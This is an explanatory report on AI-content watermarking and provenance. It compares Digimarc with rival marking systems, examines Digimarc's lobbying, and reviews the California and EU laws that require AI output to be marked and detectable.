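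Someone can also mislead people with a genuine signature. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 AI images, marked them with Pixel Seal, and then signed them with valid manifests that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. They didn't have to break any cryptography, because the C2PA standard doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture. The manifest and the watermark each passed their own check, even though the watermark indicated that the image was AI-generated and the manifest listed only an edit.

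When the team checked the watermark and credentials together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed, cropped and screenshot-like versions. This is the best evidence for Digimarc's argument that the two should be used together. But the test used a watermark that was still readable and a detector already configured for what it had to find. A forger who first removed the watermark would leave only the misleading manifest.

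### Content that nobody marked

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI images, 600 come from generators that add a watermark, and 90% of those marks survive until someone checks. The detector identifies 540 images and misses 460. Of the missed images, 60 lost their marks and 400 never had any, so a perfectly robust watermark would let the detector identify only 60 more.

Adding 1,000 real photographs without watermarks leaves 1,460 pictures in which the detector finds nothing. About 32% of those are AI images, compared with 50% of all the pictures before the check. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real, and it proves nothing about any one picture. The Verge reported that OpenAI's public checker likewise gives no definitive conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

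The share of images from generators that watermark them may be higher or lower than the assumed 60%. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators, but a few popular generators could produce most of the images.

Digimarc recognized this problem early. McCormack wrote that "nefarious actors will always have access to non-compliant GenAI engines", and that no trustworthy system had ever relied only on marking fakes. He proposed letting people mark authentic content as well.

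In the example, suppose photographers mark 700 of the 1,000 real pictures, and 90% of those marks survive. Viewers can now trace 630 real photographs to a source, which is a large gain. But the other 370 real photographs and 460 AI images show no mark. Someone who treated every unmarked picture as fake would be wrong about 45% of the time.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes the related argument that missing C2PA metadata is a reason for suspicion only if people apply provenance tools to all content, synthetic or not. That assumes a fairly centralised environment without adversaries, which the internet is not.

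Adding watermarks would be cheap. At the computing prices Kazempourradi and colleagues used, marking 1,000 twelve-megapixel photographs would cost about 3 cents with Pixel Seal or 17 cents with TrustMark. Reading marks takes more work. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to run detectors far more often than encoders, because they would check most of what people share. There are also many kinds of mark to look for, with 44 watermarking methods on C2PA's list in September 2026. The hardest part is probably persuading the makers of cameras, phones and apps to take part.

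### SynthID, Meta's marks, TrustMark and Claude

Digimarc's rivals differ most in who adds the mark and who can check it.

| System | Who adds the mark, and when | What the payload says | Who can run the detector | Is the method public? | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digimarc | Publishers, creators and brands, on finished content | Usually an identifier for a fuller record | Users of its products and browser extension, and partners | Old patents are; the current method isn't | Early software in 1998; none found for the current product |
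| Google's SynthID for images | Google and OpenAI, just after generation | That the image has a mark, plus a code Google can adapt to different models and users | Google's trusted testers as of 2025; OpenAI's checker for its own images | A paper describes the design; partners can get one version | Absent from both 2026 benchmarks |
| Meta's Pixel Seal and Video Seal | Anyone, on finished images or video | 256 bits of the user's choice | Anyone | Yes, with free code and models | Both 2026 benchmarks |
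| Adobe's TrustMark | Anyone, on finished images | 61 bits of the user's choice in the mode tested | Anyone | Yes, with free code and models | Both 2026 benchmarks |
| Anthropic's text watermark | Anthropic, while Claude writes | That Claude may have written or processed the text; any further data is undisclosed | Eligible organisations and some business customers | No | None found |

SynthID has the advantage of scale. Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and OpenAI has since adopted it. Both companies use it for a narrower purpose than Digimarc's mark serves. They use it to show whether a particular company's AI made a picture, so it can't help a photographer prove that a picture is real.

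TrustMark and Meta's watermarks compete with Digimarc more directly, because anyone can put them on a photograph and use the payload to point to a manifest. They are free, and outsiders have measured their weaknesses. The evidence for Meta's video watermarks is still limited, since Kazempourradi and colleagues tested only six short clips. Video Seal's full payload survived ordinary compression in all six clips at its best setting and in none at its worst. A buyer who chooses Digimarc pays for support, a maintained service and a closed method, but has no public figures showing that its watermark is stronger.

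Anthropic's system is the newest. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its AI model Claude adds an invisible watermark to text as it writes, and the mark survives copying and pasting. By December 2026, the current Claude models and several older ones did this, although some older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic warns that detection can fail after heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation, or when a passage is very short. It also warns that a positive result doesn't show that Claude was the author, since people use Claude to proofread and translate their own work.

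SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said how its text watermark works. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to image files but puts no watermark in the pixels, so the headline is slightly misleading about images. Anthropic's public tool, described in *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads only those credentials. A screenshot of a chart made by Claude therefore has no credential and no watermark that could be used to recover it. Digimarc's product is meant to fill this gap.

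## What Digimarc asked lawmakers for and what the laws require

Digimarc can sell watermarks, but it can't require AI developers to add them or phone makers to check for them, though a government might be able to. On 21 November 2023, Riley McCormack presented his case at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings where senators heard from companies and researchers.

### McCormack's case in Washington

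In his written statement, McCormack gave five properties that a trustworthy watermark needs:

- **Covert and machine-readable:** software can read it, and people almost never see or hear it.
- **Immutable:** it becomes part of the content, so nobody can change the information.
- **Ubiquitous:** it covers the whole picture or recording.
- **Redundant:** a detector can still find it after heavy damage.
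- **Secure:** it shares its information only in encrypted form and doesn't use open-source technology.

Immutability is a goal that no known watermark has fully met, since researchers have removed many of them. The ban on open-source technology could also help Digimarc commercially, because a federal standard with that rule would today exclude free rivals such as TrustMark and Pixel Seal. Digimarc has not followed the rule itself, since its 2025 demonstration with Adobe relied on TrustMark.

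McCormack ranked watermarks as the most critical of the three layers, above manifests and metadata, because signing a manifest doesn't stop anyone from removing or replacing it. His reason is true, but the ranking is debatable, because a watermark's identifier is useful only if there is a manifest to look up, while an intact manifest works on its own.

He wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define what counts as a digital watermark and industry to follow that definition. He also asked for marking and detection software on phones, computers, tablets, servers and televisions. If manufacturers agreed, he wrote, an ordinary software update could bring it to billions of devices within "a matter of weeks".

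Three weeks earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to work on authenticating content and labelling AI output. McCormack (2023) welcomed the order in *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, on Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, and Digimarc says the White House quoted him in an official statement. He wanted the order to also include standards for watermarking tools and a plan for detecting marks on authentic content. The order defined watermarking as embedding information that is typically difficult to remove, and he argued that metadata does not meet this definition.

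President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which closed off the most direct route to the federal standard McCormack wanted.

### AB 3211, the bill that would have required watermarks

California came much closer to giving Digimarc what it asked for. In February 2024 Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 3211, which covered AI developers, device makers and online platforms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) sets out the duties in the June version:

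- AI providers would have had to put an invisible, "maximally indelible" watermark in whatever their systems generated, and offer the public a free decoder. They would also have had to hire outside experts to try removing and forging the marks, and keep a searchable database of fingerprints for output that people could mistake for human work.
- Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices would have had to offer users a watermark option on new devices from 2026. Where feasible, they would have had to send an update to older ones.
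- Platforms with at least a million Californian users would have had to label content as synthetic, partly synthetic, nonsynthetic or of unknown provenance.

The maximum penalty was the greater of $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion.

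The original bill would also have banned distributing open-source AI generators whose watermarking users could remove, which the committee's staff thought would effectively ban open-source generative AI in California. It would have required platforms to disable the accounts of people who posted AI content without disclosing it. The committee's amendments in April removed both provisions. They also changed the decoder requirement so that a decoder only had to check one item at a time, instead of hundreds or thousands a minute.

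The staff raised two technical problems that Digimarc's testimony did not address. Someone could feed a real photograph into an AI generator and get it back unchanged except for an AI watermark, which would make genuine evidence look fake. Short texts also have little room for a hidden pattern. A watermark that consisted of using the word "banana" ten times, for example, would go unnoticed in a long document but stand out in a 100-word passage.

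McCormack (2024), in *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, from the California State Assembly Judiciary*, told lawmakers in April that the tools already existed at massive scale and that software updates could deliver them, so companies could comply in "months, not years". In June, chief product officer Sickles (2024), in *Statement from Digimarc CPO Ken Sickles from the California Senate Judiciary Committee*, praised the bill for making watermarks mandatory on AI content and for bringing marking and decoding to devices. He said that without these measures, misinformation and disinformation stood to grow by an order of magnitude, but he offered no evidence for that figure.

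McCormack's estimate of "months" was probably right for a phone maker to ship Digimarc's software in an update, but it was too short for making the whole industry's watermarks readable. That update would have to work with other companies' products, and in April 2024 nobody had agreed on how. C2PA's list of supported watermarks and its lookup service came later that year, and Digimarc and Adobe did not show a browser choosing between their two detectors until 2025.

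### Objections, late support and the end of the bill

The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, called the bill "unworkable". ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* reports that one reason was the short deadline for notifying others when a watermark failed. The deadline was 24 hours in the April version of the bill and 96 hours in the June version, and lawmakers later dropped the notification requirement.

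TechNet (2024), another trade group, led a coalition that called the requirements overly prescriptive and technologically infeasible. The coalition told senators that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken all the available watermarks and inserted fake ones. It also said that no program could watermark text, but Google had announced a text watermark a month before the hearing. The coalition had a stronger case when it said that platforms couldn't reliably detect content made with other companies' AI tools.

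Dean Ball, a policy writer sympathetic to the bill's aims, criticised its drafting in Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill*. The bill defined a "maximally indelible" watermark as one designed to be as difficult to remove as possible using state-of-the-art techniques. Ball asked whether everyone would have to switch if someone invented a stronger watermark six months after the industry settled on a standard, even if the new one harmed privacy or stopped people from downloading their own images. The bill did not specify this. It also had no size threshold, so it applied to a graduate student's small model for predicting DNA sequences as well as to ChatGPT.

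Ball also argued that a faker could strip the watermark from an AI picture, upload it and have the platform label it authentic. This objection is weaker because, by his own account, platforms would have had a separate label for content with no watermark. The faker would probably also have needed to forge a mark to get the "nonsynthetic" label.

The Assembly passed the bill in May with 62 votes in favour. By late August OpenAI supported it, and Microsoft and Adobe reportedly did too, but the Senate never voted on it. FastDemocracy's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) records that the bill went to the inactive file on 31 August at Senator Gonzalez's request. By then its title no longer contained the word "watermarking".

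### The California law that passed

A less prescriptive bill, SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, became law that year. It applied to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers had to put hidden information about the content's origin, called a "latent disclosure", in AI-generated images, video and audio. They also had to give users the option of a visible label, which the law called a "manifest disclosure" and which is unrelated to a C2PA manifest. Finally, they had to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system had made or altered a file. Text was exempt.

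The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) that the bill "very carefully avoids the term 'watermark'". A provider could use a watermark or choose another method. The committee also suggested that a provider could recognise its own output by keeping a record of cryptographic hashes, which would need no mark. Hashes would help with the checking tool, but not with the separate duty to include a disclosure in the content.

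Digimarc does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 942. The committee listed PERK Advocacy and Transparency Coalition.ai as the bill's supporters. Digimarc's absence from that list is weak evidence that it stayed out of the debate, because the company was also missing from the Assembly committee's list of AB 3211's supporters shortly before McCormack testified on that bill.

SB 942 was due to start on 1 January 2026, but in October 2025 another bill by Wicks, AB 853, delayed it until 2 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). AB 853 also revived parts of AB 3211 in a milder form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) summarises the new duties. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute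 for standard provenance data and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly remove that data, as far as technically feasible. Cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must embed a latent disclosure by default and give users a choice about it.

The ban on stripping metadata could reduce the need for Digimarc's watermark, because if large platforms keep the metadata, fewer records will need to be recovered. Screenshots and smaller websites would still remove some of it.

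A third bill, SB 1000, revised the Act and took effect when it became law on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters (2026), the new version removes the million-user threshold, so small developers now have the same duties as large ones. It also drops the visible-label option. Critics feared that visible labels were easy to fake and that people would assume anything unlabelled was real. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored AB 3211, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where something came from.

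A latent disclosure must now identify the provider and the AI system, give the time and date, include a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. It can do this directly or through a link to a permanent website. A Digimarc payload usually holds a short identifier or link of this kind. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and must work with widely recognised industry standards. But the legislature called for "technologically agnostic" law in its findings, so a provider doesn't have to use a watermark.

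SB 1000 also lets a provider limit access to its checking tool to prevent misuse. This change is sensible because an open detector is so useful to attackers. The penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, is far lower than AB 3211's.

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The requirement covers text, unlike California's law. The Act's explanatory text lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques, which providers can use alone or together. The methods they choose must be reliable, interoperable, effective and robust as far as technically feasible. AI that mainly assists with standard editing is exempt.

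eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026) reported that the European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026. The Commission published guidelines on 20 July. ComplexDiscovery stresses that the code is voluntary but Article 50 is mandatory. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A draft of the code asked signatories to combine marking techniques, including metadata, invisible watermarks, and fingerprinting or internal logs. Freshfields notes that the draft allowed third parties to supply these techniques and asked for a free detector. According to Slaughter and May, the final code encourages platforms to preserve metadata. The firm also warns that it could be hard to decide who is liable when someone removes a well-made mark and spreads the fake. California's ban on stripping will be stricter on this point.

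Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had a grace period to meet the marking requirement, which ended on 2 December. The chairs of the working group on marking said in a statement that California's Act had helped them negotiate the European rules and that the two are aligned (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026).

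Digimarc says it contributed to the code but does not say what it proposed. *Making Generative AI Safer* (Guinard and Rodriguez, 2026), a post written for Digimarc, acknowledges that the Act does not dictate a particular way of marking content. It argues that metadata alone may not be robust enough and recommends combining Content Credentials with a watermark. This is a reasonable reading of the robustness requirement, but it is also a sales pitch, and the post invites readers to contact the company.

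The table compares what Digimarc asked US lawmakers for with the bill it supported and the laws now in force.

| Digimarc's request | AB 3211, June 2024 (not passed) | California law | EU Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks on AI output | Required | Hidden disclosure; method open | Machine-readable mark; method open |
| A way to mark authentic content | Option on new recording devices from 2026 | Default on new capture devices from 2028 | Not covered |
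| Widely available detectors | Free decoder from each AI provider | Free tool from each AI provider; platform checks from 2027 | Output must be detectable; draft code asked for a free detector |
| Marking and detection on all kinds of device | Recording devices only | Marking on capture devices only | No |
| An official watermarking standard | State could adopt existing standards | Relies on industry standards | Voluntary code |
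| No open-source watermarks | No | No | No |

### Who would need to buy from Digimarc

Digimarc sells the technology it asked lawmakers to require. This interest doesn't make its advice wrong, since its executives were open about who employed them and much of the expertise on watermarks is in companies that sell them. But Digimarc was losing money at the time of the California hearings, and a legal mandate could have greatly improved its prospects.

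Even AB 3211 did not require anyone to buy Digimarc's product, since a developer could have built its own watermark, as Google did. The phrase "maximally indelible" might still have helped Digimarc. A vendor claiming to have the strongest mark could have told customers that anything weaker was illegal, and they would have found that claim hard to check.

Under the laws that passed, companies have several other ways to comply:

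- **Marking AI output:** a developer can attach Content Credentials and add its own watermark or a free one such as TrustMark. Credentials alone are a riskier choice in California, because metadata is not extraordinarily difficult to remove.
- **Checking tools:** a developer can build its own. SB 1000 also allows it to send users to a compatible third-party tool, which gives Digimarc something to sell but gives its competitors the same opening.
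- **Cameras and phones:** nothing in California's rules for capture devices specifically calls for a watermark, so manufacturers could try to comply with signed Content Credentials.
- **Platforms:** a platform can read and display credentials that are still attached to a file.

California requires platforms to detect standard provenance data "embedded into or attached to" content. If regulators decided that this includes watermarks on C2PA's list, platforms would need detectors for dozens of methods, including Digimarc's. That would come close to the widespread detection McCormack asked for, though no one would be required to use Digimarc's watermark on new content.
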